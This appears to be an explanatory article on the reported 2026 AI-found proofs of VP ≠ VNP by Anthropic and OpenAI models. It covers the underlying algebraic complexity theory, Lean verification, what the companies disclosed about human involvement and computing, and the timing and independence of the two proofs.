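# How AI Research Models Found the 2026 Proofs That VP ≠ VNP

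## The conjecture and the tools needed to follow its proof

VP ≠ VNP, also known as Valiant's conjecture, is a statement in algebraic complexity theory, the branch of computer science concerned with how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. VP is the set of polynomials that can be computed with a reasonable number of these operations. VNP is the set of polynomials formed by adding up exponentially many values of a polynomial in VP. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that VNP is strictly larger than VP. On 23 November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof found by an unreleased model that the company uses internally.

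The companies disclosed little about how their models found the proofs, so much of the evidence has to come from the proofs themselves, their dates and comparable cases. To weigh that evidence, readers need to know what the conjecture claims, how much progress people had made on it, and what a computer-checked proof certifies.

### Determinant and permanent

Take a 2×2 matrix with first row $a, b$ and second row $c, d$. Its determinant and its permanent are

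$$\det = ad - bc, \qquad \mathrm{per} = ad + bc.$$

With the entries 1, 2, 3, 4 the determinant is −2 and the permanent is 10. For an $n \times n$ matrix the rule is to pick one entry from each row, never using a column twice, multiply the picked entries, and add up the products over all possible ways of picking. Each way of picking is a permutation $\sigma$ of the columns:

$$\det(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \mathrm{sgn}(\sigma) \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}, \qquad \mathrm{per}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}.$$

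The sign $\mathrm{sgn}(\sigma)$ is +1 if an even number of swaps produces $\sigma$ and −1 if an odd number does. The permanent is the sum of the same products without the signs.

The permanent looks simpler than the determinant but is far harder to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so Gaussian elimination can clear everything below the diagonal and then multiply the diagonal entries. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. This method doesn't work for permanents because the same step changes the permanent from 10 to −2.

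The fastest known algebraic methods for the permanent rest on a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963:

$$\mathrm{per}(A) = \sum_{I} (-1)^{|I|} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \notin I} a_{ij}.$$

Here $I$ runs over all sets of columns. For each $I$, we delete the columns in $I$, add up what remains of each row, and multiply the row sums together. For the 2×2 matrix, the formula gives $(a+b)(c+d) - bd - ac = ad + bc$.

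The definition of the permanent of a 30×30 matrix has 30! products, about 2.7 × 10³². Ryser's formula has $2^{30}$ terms, one for each set of columns. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), a Naru News explainer for lay readers, gives about 970 billion steps for the formula, which assumes that the calculation starts afresh for each set. Ordering the sets so that each differs from the last by one column reduces this to roughly $30 \cdot 2^{30}$, or 32 billion. Elimination finds the determinant in roughly $30^3$ steps, or 27,000. At a billion steps a second, Ryser's formula with this ordering would take about half a minute. For a 60×60 matrix it would take about 2,200 years, while elimination would still finish in a fraction of a millisecond.

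### Circuits, VP and VNP

Proving that no fast method exists requires a precise definition of a method, which here is an arithmetic circuit. A circuit starts from variables and constants, and each step adds or multiplies two expressions already available. Its size is the number of operations. A circuit that can use each intermediate result only once is called a formula. Reusing results can make a circuit much smaller. For example, repeated squaring computes $x^{1024}$ in ten multiplications, while a formula needs 1,023.

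*Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (Bürgisser, 2024) gives the standard definitions, which concern families of polynomials, each with one polynomial for every $n$. A family belongs to VP if its number of variables, its degree and the size of its smallest circuits all grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Without the limit on degree, VP would include $x^{2^n}$, which has exponential degree but takes only $n$ squarings to compute. A circuit may use any constant, however complicated, without having to compute it. The circuits for different $n$ may also be completely different, with no known method for finding them, and a lower bound has to rule out all of them.

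The determinant is in VP, but Gaussian elimination does not show this directly because it uses division, which these circuits do not allow. In 1973, Volker Strassen found a general way to remove divisions, and later division-free methods give circuits of size about $n^4$ for an $n \times n$ matrix.

A family $f_n$ belongs to VNP if one can write it as

$$f_n(x) = \sum_{e \in \{0,1\}^m} g_n(x, e),$$

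where $g_n$ is in VP and $m$, the number of variables summed over, grows at most polynomially. Each term is cheap, and there are $2^m$ of them. Ryser's formula already has this shape. Let $e_j = 1$ mean that column $j$ stays and $e_j = 0$ that it goes; then

$$\mathrm{per}(x) = \sum_{e \in \{0,1\}^n} \ \prod_{j=1}^{n} (2e_j - 1) \ \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j x_{ij}.$$

The first product gives the sign. Each term of the outer sum takes about $2n^2$ operations to compute, so the permanent is in VNP. Every family in VP is also in VNP, since a sum may have just one term. If the two classes were equal, every such exponentially large sum of easily computed terms could be computed in polynomially many operations.

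### Why one polynomial decides the question

Valiant's 1979 conference paper, "Completeness classes in algebra", defined these classes and proved that the permanent is complete for VNP (over most number systems, as explained below). Completeness means that every polynomial in a VNP family can be obtained from the permanent of a matrix of polynomial size by replacing the matrix entries with suitable variables and constants. This replacement requires no computation, so if the permanent had small circuits, everything in VNP would have them too. VP ≠ VNP is therefore equivalent to the claim that the permanent has no small circuits.

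The proof treats a matrix as a network in which the entry $a_{ij}$ is the weight of an arrow from node $i$ to node $j$. Each permutation splits the nodes into closed loops, and the permanent is the sum of the weights of all the ways to cover the network with such loops. Valiant designed small pieces of network that act as logical conditions. In Bürgisser's version, one piece consists of three nodes inserted between two arrows, with weights chosen so that the coverings that use one arrow without the other cancel out. Pieces like this can encode a sum over 0/1 values. If $g$ has a formula with fewer than $s$ operations, the sum of $g$ over all values of $e$ becomes the permanent of a matrix with $6s$ rows. A piece with the same properties for determinants would imply that VP = VNP, but the equations for such a piece have no solution.

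Two of the weights in that piece are ½ and −½, which don't exist in every number system the conjecture covers. It covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations, such as the real numbers or the remainders after division by a prime. In a field of characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so there is no ½. In such a field, +1 and −1 are also the same number, so the signs in the determinant disappear. As Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the permanent is then the same as the determinant, and is easy to compute.

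Another polynomial has to carry the conjecture there. Valiant showed that the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is complete over every field. It keeps only those products of the permanent whose permutation runs through all $n$ nodes in a single loop. For $n = 3$ that leaves two of the six:

$$\mathrm{HC}_3 = x_{12}x_{23}x_{31} + x_{13}x_{32}x_{21}.$$

If $x_{ij}$ is 1 where a road leads from town $i$ to town $j$ and 0 elsewhere, the polynomial counts the round trips that visit every town exactly once. Whether the conjecture is true over a field depends only on the field's characteristic, so a full proof must cover every characteristic and can use any complete family. Anthropic's paper is titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field", according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*.

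### Lower bounds before the proofs

A lower bound is a proof that every circuit for a polynomial needs at least a stated number of operations. For the permanent, a bound of about $n^2$ is immediate, since a circuit must use each of the $n^2$ matrix entries. For decades nobody proved a noticeably better bound. In 2024 Bürgisser wrote that still no one knew how to prove a bound of order $n^2 \log n$ for the permanent or the determinant.

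Such bounds did exist for some other polynomials. Strassen proved the first one in 1973 using Bézout's theorem, a classical result about how many solutions a system of polynomial equations can have. In 1983, Walter Baur and Strassen extended the method by showing that any circuit for a polynomial can be turned into a circuit for all its partial derivatives that is only a constant factor larger. This gives a lower bound of about $N \log N$ operations for certain polynomials in $N$ variables, including $x_1^N + \dots + x_N^N$. It remained the best lower bound on unrestricted circuits for any explicit polynomial of moderate degree.

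In the summer of 2026, the lower bound on the number of operations needed to compute the permanent rose from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $n^2 \log\log n$. The proof appears in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results by an internal model. The improvement is small, since $\log\log n$ is only a little over 4 for a matrix with a million rows. In an August 2026 blog post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Scott Aaronson found this the most exciting of the ten results. Two commenters disagreed because the proof applies the Baur–Strassen method. One of them added that the same argument cannot tell the permanent from polynomials that do have small circuits, so it was hard to see how it could lead towards VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson replied that if the step was so easy, it was strange that the bound had stayed at $n^2$ for so long.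 The commenters' point about the method matters more for what came next, because a bound of this type offered no clue about how to prove one that exceeds every power of $n$.

Formulas are weaker than circuits, and the lower bounds proved for them are larger. K. Kalorkoti showed in 1985 that formulas for the determinant need about $n^3$ operations. OpenAI's collection and *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, a paper on Anthropic's site, both raise the lower bound for the permanent to about $n^4/\log n$.

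Theorists had much more success with artificially restricted circuits. *Symmetric Arithmetic Circuits* (2020) proves that circuits that respect the symmetries of the matrix must have exponential size to compute the permanent, but can be small for the determinant over fields of characteristic 0. This contrast is unusual. An earlier exponential bound, for circuits with only three layers over finite fields, applies equally to the determinant, so it reflects the weakness of three layers more than the difficulty of the permanent. More recently Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas, and then Forbes, proved lower bounds for circuits with any fixed number of layers. *AC0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove...*, by Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret, starts from these results. The November proofs establish a superpolynomial bound for general circuits, which had remained out of reach. The bound grows faster than every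 fixed power of $n$ but more slowly than an exponential.

### Geometric complexity theory

The best-known plan of attack recast the question as how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the $n \times n$ permanent, if its entries may be constants, variables or simple sums of these. For $n = 2$, flipping one sign is enough, since the matrix with rows $(a, -b)$ and $(c, d)$ has determinant $ad + bc$. George Pólya asked in 1913 whether sign changes could work for larger matrices, and Gábor Szegő showed the same year that they cannot. The 3×3 permanent needs a 7×7 determinant. In general a matrix with $2^n - 1$ rows is enough. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) gives $n^2/2$ as the best lower bound then known, a result of Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre from 2004. VP ≠ VNP implies that no polynomial size is enough. The converse is not known, because VP may contain families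 that small determinants cannot express.

In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed using algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry to settle the determinant question, and they called this programme geometric complexity theory. They considered the set of all polynomials obtained from the $n \times n$ determinant by invertible linear changes of its variables, together with all limits of those polynomials. If the $m \times m$ permanent equals an $n \times n$ determinant, then the permanent, multiplied by a power of an extra variable to make the degrees agree, lies in this set. Mulmuley and Sohoni conjectured that for every exponent $c$, with $n = m^c$, the multiplied permanent lies outside the set for infinitely many $m$.

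Including limits means also ruling out border circuits, which need only approximate a polynomial arbitrarily closely. Approximation can take fewer operations than exact computation. For example, $((x + \varepsilon y)^3 - x^3)/3\varepsilon$ tends to $x^2y$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks and uses two cubes, whereas writing $x^2y$ exactly as a combination of cubes takes three. *Boundaries of VP and VNP* (2016) notes that every known algebraic lower bound for the permanent also held for approximation, so the extra requirement had made little difference in practice. Still, proving the Mulmuley–Sohoni conjecture would not have been enough to prove Valiant's. *An overview of mathematical issues arising in the Geometric complexity theory approach* (2009) explains that the Mulmuley–Sohoni conjecture separates VNP from the class that determinants capture, but does not by itself separate VNP from VP.

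The programme was appealing because it made use of symmetry. The determinant stays the same if one multiplies the matrix on either side by a matrix of determinant 1, or swaps its rows with its columns. Up to a constant factor, it is the only polynomial of its degree with all these symmetries. One can use representation theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to sort the functions on a set like the one above into types and count how often each type occurs. If some type occurred more often for the permanent than for the determinant, the permanent could not lie in the determinant's set. Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped for the simplest case, a type that occurs for the permanent but never for the determinant.

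In 2019 Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no such type exists once $n$ is at least $m^{25}$, so such types cannot prove the superpolynomial bound that the programme needed. Their proof depends heavily on the padding with the extra variable, and a version of the programme without padding is still possible. Comparing the counts when neither is zero is also still possible, but mathematicians know hardly anything about the counts for the determinant. Aaronson observes that neither of the 2026 proofs uses this programme.

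### The difference from P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether P and NP differ remains open, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP does not settle it.

One reason is that arithmetic circuits are more limited than ordinary computers. They only add and multiply, and they must produce the right polynomial whatever numbers go in. They cannot read a single digit, compare two numbers or choose the next step based on the result. A lower bound for them therefore does not rule out a program that computes permanents quickly by working on bits.

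Another reason is that VNP, despite its name, is about counting. If a 0/1 matrix records which of $n$ workers can do which of $n$ jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give everyone a suitable job. Deciding whether such a way exists is easy, but counting them all is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, as Valiant also proved in 1979. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the proper Boolean counterpart of the theorem in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity the day after the proofs appeared. It states that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, of polynomial size and with about $(\log n)^2$ layers, cannot compute the functions in #P. This is weaker than the statement that NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits, but even this weaker statement does not follow from VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow illustrates the gap between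 Boolean and arithmetic circuits with an example. Deciding whether a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, but one can test whether an arithmetic circuit from VP computes anything other than zero by plugging in random numbers.

In the other direction, if VP equalled VNP over the field with two elements, NP problems would have polynomial-size Boolean circuits. A similar argument works for the complex numbers if one assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic released a proof of that hypothesis shortly before the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Anyone who wanted to prove the circuit version of P ≠ NP therefore had to prove VP ≠ VNP too, and in this sense *A primer on the closure of algebraic complexity classes under factoring* (2025) calls the problem a stepping stone.

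### Lean, its kernel and statement match

Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every logical step. A proof for human readers skips what seems obvious and builds on centuries of published work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a Lean proof must include every step. It also starts from the small part of mathematics already translated into Lean. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Errors in the rest of Lean, including the tools that search for missing steps, do no damage because the kernel checks whatever those parts produce. The same is true of errors made by an AI model that writes the proof. An author can assume extra axioms or leave a placeholder where a proof should be, but Lean can list all the axioms and placeholders that a given theorem depends on.

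The kernel does not check statement match, which is whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the theorem in the paper. Suppose someone defines VP and VNP in Lean, limits the degree of the polynomials in VP, and forgets the limit for the polynomials $g_n$ used to define VNP. Then $x^{2^n}$ belongs to this faulty VNP, because $n$ squarings compute it, but not to VP, because its degree is too high. The Lean statement "VP ≠ VNP" then has a proof of a few lines, which the kernel would correctly accept, although it does not prove Valiant's conjecture. To catch this error, a person or another AI model has to compare the definitions and final statement in Lean with those in the paper. This is much less work than reading the whole proof, since the kernel checks the steps in between.

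## What Anthropic and OpenAI said about the models, the people and the computing

Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs as files in public repositories on GitHub, a site where people share code. Each repository has a README, a text file that introduces its contents, and OpenAI's also has a change log. Most of what the companies said about how the proofs were made is in these files. The fullest press account of Anthropic's files is Faisal's. The fullest account of OpenAI's is *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元). The details below about the files come from press accounts like these, and "undisclosed" means that none of them gives the item.

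### Anthropic's account

Anthropic attributes the proof to an internal research model from its Claude family of AI models. The coverage doesn't give a version number or explain how this model differs from the Claude models on sale. Because the model is unreleased, nobody outside the company can rerun it on the problem to see how often it succeeds or how much help it needs.

According to the README, the model discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced the Lean proof. The paper has 70 pages, and the Lean proof has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. The reporter 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the same division of work and adds that Claude converted its proof into Lean code. This wording suggests that Claude first wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language. It may still have used Lean during the search, checking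 steps with Lean's kernel and dropping those that failed. A model that works this way can catch many of its own mistakes without asking a person. In the press reports, Anthropic does not say whether Claude did this.

The paper's author line is "Claude · Anthropic", with no person's name. In Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, 新智元 reports that Claude worked with the mathematician Alpöge from 6 October to 16 November. No account of the VP ≠ VNP proof mentions a mathematician in a similar role. This is some evidence that no person supplied major mathematical ideas, but it is limited because companies differ in what they think is worth mentioning.

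Anthropic says its researchers helped improve the presentation and mentions no other human contribution. It has not disclosed who they were, how many there were or how long they worked. Their help could have ranged from correcting a few typos to reorganizing the whole paper. An earlier proof by OpenAI needed extensive rewriting. In October 2026 both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture that every algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and a team spent ten days rewriting it, according to a report in *Science* cited in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

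If Anthropic's researchers did anything similar for VP ≠ VNP, they wrote some of the paper's explanations and perhaps chose the order of its steps. The text may therefore not accurately show how the model reasoned. For example, a clear introduction to a difficult lemma may come from someone who struggled to understand the first draft. The choice of lemmas is better evidence of the model's reasoning, since people can improve the presentation of a proof without changing its logical content.

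Anthropic checked the proof with Lean and a second checking program that runs automatically when the files change. Only AI readers judged whether the Lean theorem matches the theorem in the paper. Anthropic said that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it was released. Naru News reported that this was still true on 25 November, and the next day 张 wrote that no mathematician had yet completed a full check by hand.

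Whether the AI readers were copies of the model that wrote the proof has not been disclosed. For ETH, Anthropic did say that "other instances of the same models" had reviewed the Lean proof. Copies can catch slips, because each starts afresh and may find an error that another missed. They are less likely to catch a misunderstanding they all share, such as a wrong idea of what a standard definition requires.

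Anthropic released the paper as a research artifact and does not maintain the repository or accept contributions to it, so a mathematician who finds a gap or a confusing passage cannot submit a correction there. It is also unclear who would answer questions about the proof, because the only named author is a model.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has said less about its own proof. It credits an unnamed internal model and, as 新智元 points out, does not even specify whether it is a GPT model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a statement of 6 October, attributed the first large batch of results in the same repository to an "internal frontier model" and linked that phrase to the company's page on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The November proof may come from the same model, a later version or a different system. This matters for measuring progress,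 because either the early October model could already prove VP ≠ VNP given more time or a better attempt, or the ability to find such a proof appeared within weeks.

The 30-page paper lists OpenAI as its only author, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether employees, a model or both wrote the published text. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the October results on Lance Fortnow's website, summarizes the README from that time, in which OpenAI stated that its unreleased model had produced the manuscripts. The model therefore probably drafted the VP ≠ VNP paper too. But the ten-day rewrite of the ETH proof came after that README, and a draft on such a famous conjecture would be an obvious candidate for a similar rewrite.

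The authorship of the Lean code is also undisclosed, but an AI model almost certainly wrote most of it. The code has about 440,000 lines. OpenAI wrote in its change log that it had the result on 6 November, 17 days before the release. If work on the Lean version began then, the code grew by an average of nearly 26,000 lines a day. Some of it may come from earlier projects, and automatic tools can produce long files quickly, but people could hardly have written most of it at that pace.

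OpenAI has not disclosed what its people did for this proof. Its October statement describes only general procedures. The company had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, about how to release AI results. OpenAI set up rules for revising and citing the papers, and promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. Those promises applied to the November paper, but the coverage does not reveal whether employees carried them out by editing the text themselves or by instructing a model to do so.

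OpenAI's Lean proof covers exact circuits. The paper also contains a lower bound for border circuits, which need only approximate the permanent, but that bound had no Lean version at release. In the October README, OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results" in its collection "could have issues", and the same caution is reasonable here. The missing Lean version is also a small clue about the process, since at least one part of the argument reached its published form without being checked by Lean's kernel.

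OpenAI had recruited Ryan Williams of MIT as an outside reviewer for the ETH proof, and he brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. They took no payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and warned readers not to treat their involvement as certification of the proof. The coverage of VP ≠ VNP mentions no such panel and names nobody who read OpenAI's proof before release or compared its Lean theorem with the paper.

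### What is undisclosed

The table sets out the two accounts side by side.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Internal research model of Claude, version undisclosed | Unnamed internal model |
| Who found the argument? | The model | The model |
| Who wrote the paper? | The model; researchers helped with presentation | Undisclosed; the company is the listed author |
| Who wrote the Lean code? | The model | Undisclosed; almost certainly a model |
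| What else did people do? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| What checked the steps? | Lean and a second checking program | Lean, for exact circuits only |
| Who compared the Lean theorem with the paper? | AI readers | Undisclosed |
| Had a human mathematician checked the proof at release? | No | Undisclosed |
| Who chose the problem? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| What prompts and source material did the model get? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
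| How many agents, how much time and how much money? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The missing computing figures are hard to estimate from other results because those vary so much. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the October batch took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result. For its Navier–Stokes proof, however, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. The VP ≠ VNP proof could have needed an amount of computing anywhere in that range, or perhaps more.

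A figure for computing would help to show how the proof was found, for example whether a single model worked for a day along one line of thought or thousands of agents tried different approaches, most of which failed. The published proof could look the same in both cases, because a paper normally leaves out the failures. Cost also determines who else could do such work. A university department could pay for a few hours of a commercial model, but not for a run with thousands of agents over several days.

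The inputs matter just as much, because a prompt might contain only the statement of the conjecture, or it might add a plan of attack, papers and notes from earlier attempts. Anthropic's paper lists more than a hundred references, including a manuscript by OpenAI. Either the model had access to recent work or someone added references later, perhaps while improving the presentation. The list alone doesn't show which of those papers the model used to find the argument.

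Later coverage did not fill these gaps. In posts on 24 November, Fortnow (on Computational Complexity) and Aaronson explained the mathematics and its significance but not how the models were set up. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, discussed both proofs on 3 December but gave no information about prompts, computing or the people involved. One of the companies may have published a figure that these writers did not mention.

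Anthropic has given more details about other results. For ETH, it wrote that its model had found the faster algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input", where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For an August result on the Riemann zeta function, it described what was done by each of 60 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task. So Anthropic evidently keeps such records for at least some projects and does not treat all of them as secret. It is unclear why similar details are missing for VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic may have been in a hurry, since OpenAI's proof appeared only hours later, but there is no evidence that it knew a rival proof was coming.

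### Degrees of autonomy

Whether a model proved VP ≠ VNP "by itself" depends on whether one means choosing the problem, finding the idea for a proof, writing the proof or checking it. The record supports the claims that each company's model found the idea and that Anthropic's model did most of the writing. At Anthropic, checking took place largely without people, but the record is too thin to tell whether the same was true at OpenAI. There is no evidence that either model chose the problem.

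A model could have looked over a field and decided on its own that VP ≠ VNP was worth attempting, a researcher could have assigned it this specific conjecture, or staff could have given it a long list of open problems. OpenAI's earlier results fit either of the last two. The October collection contains a cubic lower bound on the size of determinant needed to express the permanent, where the best bound had been quadratic, and results on circuits with three and with five layers. These look like progress in a deliberate effort to prove Valiant's conjecture. But the same collection has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone, on subjects as different as bin packing, integer multiplication and edit distance, so the permanent may have been just one item on a long list.

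People at both companies had good reason to pick this conjecture. Konstantin Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine that AI companies seem especially keen to resolve P versus NP, and that many experts saw VP ≠ VNP as a prerequisite. Some outsiders have openly chosen to pursue P ≠ NP. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Pace Nielsen describes a website where people contribute money and agents to a joint search for a proof. People chose that problem, and the agents do the searching. The two companies may well have worked the same way, although neither has confirmed it.

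Choosing a famous conjecture also gives the model the expected answer. Valiant had already conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, so the model could concentrate on proving that no small circuits exist instead of also looking for one. With ETH, the expected answer was wrong, so a model asked only to prove it could not have succeeded. VP ≠ VNP was a cleaner task in this respect, but success with it is weaker evidence of a model's ability to decide what is true.

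The companies credit their models most clearly with finding the idea, but a model can be said to have discovered a result after very different amounts of human help. A person may have just entered the conjecture and waited, or may also have suggested techniques, restarted stalled runs or picked the most promising of several drafts. For the zeta result, Claude was sceptical at first and succeeded only "after some encouraging prompts". Such prompts need not contain any mathematics, but they reflect a person's judgment that the problem deserves more effort. Anthropic used similar encouragement when Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture about polynomial maps. Whether the VP ≠ VNP proof needed encouragement has not been disclosed, and the phrase "no human input" applies only to ETH.

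Both companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they sell AI models and benefit from a story in which the model did everything. But Anthropic volunteered some facts that weaken its announcement, above all that no mathematician had checked the proof, which makes its account more credible. A company is also unlikely to invent the central claim when many of its employees would know it was false. A brief statement is more likely to leave out help that seemed unimportant to the people who gave it. Such omissions can lead to disputes. The Next Web reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the company's work on Navier–Stokes began. Dated prompts and a log of the run would be much better evidence than either side's memory, and similar records would resolve most of the open questions about how the VP ≠ VNP proofs were found.

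A paper with three human authors is a useful comparison for how the two proofs were written up. On the day the proofs appeared, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which are the networks of least total weight that connect a given set of points. Aaronson quotes their two-sentence explanation of who did what. They said the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it. They also gave the effort settings at which they had run the model.

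Going by these statements, the spanning-tree algorithm and Anthropic's proof are similar in who had the idea but differ in what happened next. Khanna and his co-authors understood their proof well enough to simplify it, and they put their names to it. Anthropic's model wrote its own paper, and the researchers who improved the presentation did not check the proof as mathematicians. OpenAI's paper can't be compared in this way because OpenAI has not disclosed what roles people and the model played in writing it.

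Autonomy in checking has to be judged by a slightly different standard, because the Lean kernel involves no AI judgment. Only the comparison between the Lean theorem and the paper needed a reader, and Anthropic left that to AI readers. This made the checking highly autonomous, but that reflects a decision by people more than the model's ability, since the company could have asked a complexity theorist to read the definitions and the final statement before release.

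## When each proof was found and whether the two were independent

Anthropic published first, uploading its files to its GitHub repository at 21:43 UTC on 23 November. OpenAI uploaded its files to its own repository 3 hours and 47 minutes later, at 01:30 UTC on 24 November. In San Francisco, where both companies have their headquarters, both uploads happened on Monday the 23rd, at 1:43 and 5:30 p.m. This explains why the OpenAI file linked in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a reader's news item by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, has 23 November in its name.

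Only 新智元 gives exact times, which are in Beijing time. Other accounts are less precise but consistent with them. 张 says the two releases were about four hours apart, and Faisal reports that Anthropic posted its paper late on 23 November.

### What the timestamps establish

The two times above are for merges, which add a finished set of changes to the main version of the files in a GitHub repository. Both repositories were already public, because the companies had used them for other proofs in October, so merging the files published them. GitHub's servers record the time of any merge made on the site, so that time is good evidence of when the files were published. Each individual change also has a date, but this is much weaker evidence, because it comes from the computer of whoever made the change, and that person can set it to anything.

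A merge time shows only the latest date a proof could have been found, but OpenAI almost certainly had most of its Lean code and paper before Anthropic published. To write all 440,000 lines of Lean after seeing Anthropic's paper, OpenAI would have had to produce nearly 2,000 lines a minute, all accepted by the kernel, along with a 30-page paper. The files don't show whether it had the work for a day or for months.

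OpenAI dates its proof to 6 November in its change log, but 新智元 points out that the company offered no evidence for that date. A standard way to support such a date without revealing the proof is to post a hash of the manuscript. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes the string completely. If OpenAI had posted one on 6 November, nobody could have worked out the proof from it, but anyone could have confirmed later that the manuscript already existed. No account of the release mentions a hash.

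It is also unclear what OpenAI meant by having the result on 6 November. It may have had a complete Lean proof, or only a model's first draft that nobody had confirmed. Anthropic has given no discovery date, so even if OpenAI's date is right, outsiders can't tell whose model found a proof first.

### The October precedent

Exactly four weeks earlier, the two companies had published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Novaknown reports that both models found the refutation on 16 October and that both companies announced it on 26 October. OpenAI published first that time, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), written two days after the announcements.

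| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Both models refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The companies' statements |
| 26 October | OpenAI, then Anthropic, publishes a refutation | Public releases |
| 6 November | OpenAI obtains its proof of VP ≠ VNP | OpenAI's statement |
| Undisclosed | Anthropic obtains its proof of VP ≠ VNP | None |
| 23 November, 21:43 UTC | Anthropic publishes its proof | Merge time |
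| 24 November, 01:30 UTC | OpenAI publishes its proof | Merge time |

Rewriting the paper accounts for the ten days between OpenAI's discovery and its announcement, and the manuscript is dated 25 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the announcement of 26 October, describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the new results. The experts also advised the company on how to release each result. So some people outside OpenAI knew about the work before the public did, and Anthropic could have heard about it. That might explain why Anthropic published on the same day, but not how its model found its refutation on 16 October, when OpenAI's model had only just found its own.

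Both papers give the same running time for a formula with $n$ variables, $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. A copied argument would give the same bound, but so could two separate attempts that combined the same known tools, because the bound usually follows from the method. If the companies' dates are right, neither model could have read the other's paper, since neither paper was public on 16 October.

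Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, calls the October results independent, and miho says the same of the November proofs. Neither explains how anyone established this. The evidence of independence is somewhat better for the November proofs, because they differ more from each other than the October results do. 新智元 reports that they use different methods and prove different lower bounds, while 张 says they share some similar ideas but differ at key steps.

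### Shared literature and similar models

If the two discoveries were independent, chance alone is a poor explanation for why they came so close together after 47 years without a proof. More plausibly, both companies trained their models on much the same mathematical literature, and both models became good enough to find a proof at about the same time. The October refutations fit this explanation, as does earlier work on the permanent, in which both companies had reached the same lower bound for formulas.

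A similar case occurred in September 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 12 hours after Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems with the help of AI. Quanta Magazine reports that both efforts relied heavily on the work of the mathematician Diego Córdoba. A shared starting point makes two groups more likely to finish at about the same time, even if they never communicate.

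The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* describes a smaller case. One team was the MIT doctoral student Seyoon Ragavan, and the other was the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai. They used the same OpenAI model but took different approaches, and they submitted their papers three hours apart. Scientific American suggests that such near collisions may happen when separate researchers can put the same question to the same model, and that this makes it less clear what counts as independent discovery. The models behind the VP ≠ VNP proofs came from different companies, so those two searches had less in common than the two in quantum cryptography.

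### Rumours and published results

The companies can hear about each other's work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. No similar rumour about VP ≠ VNP is known.

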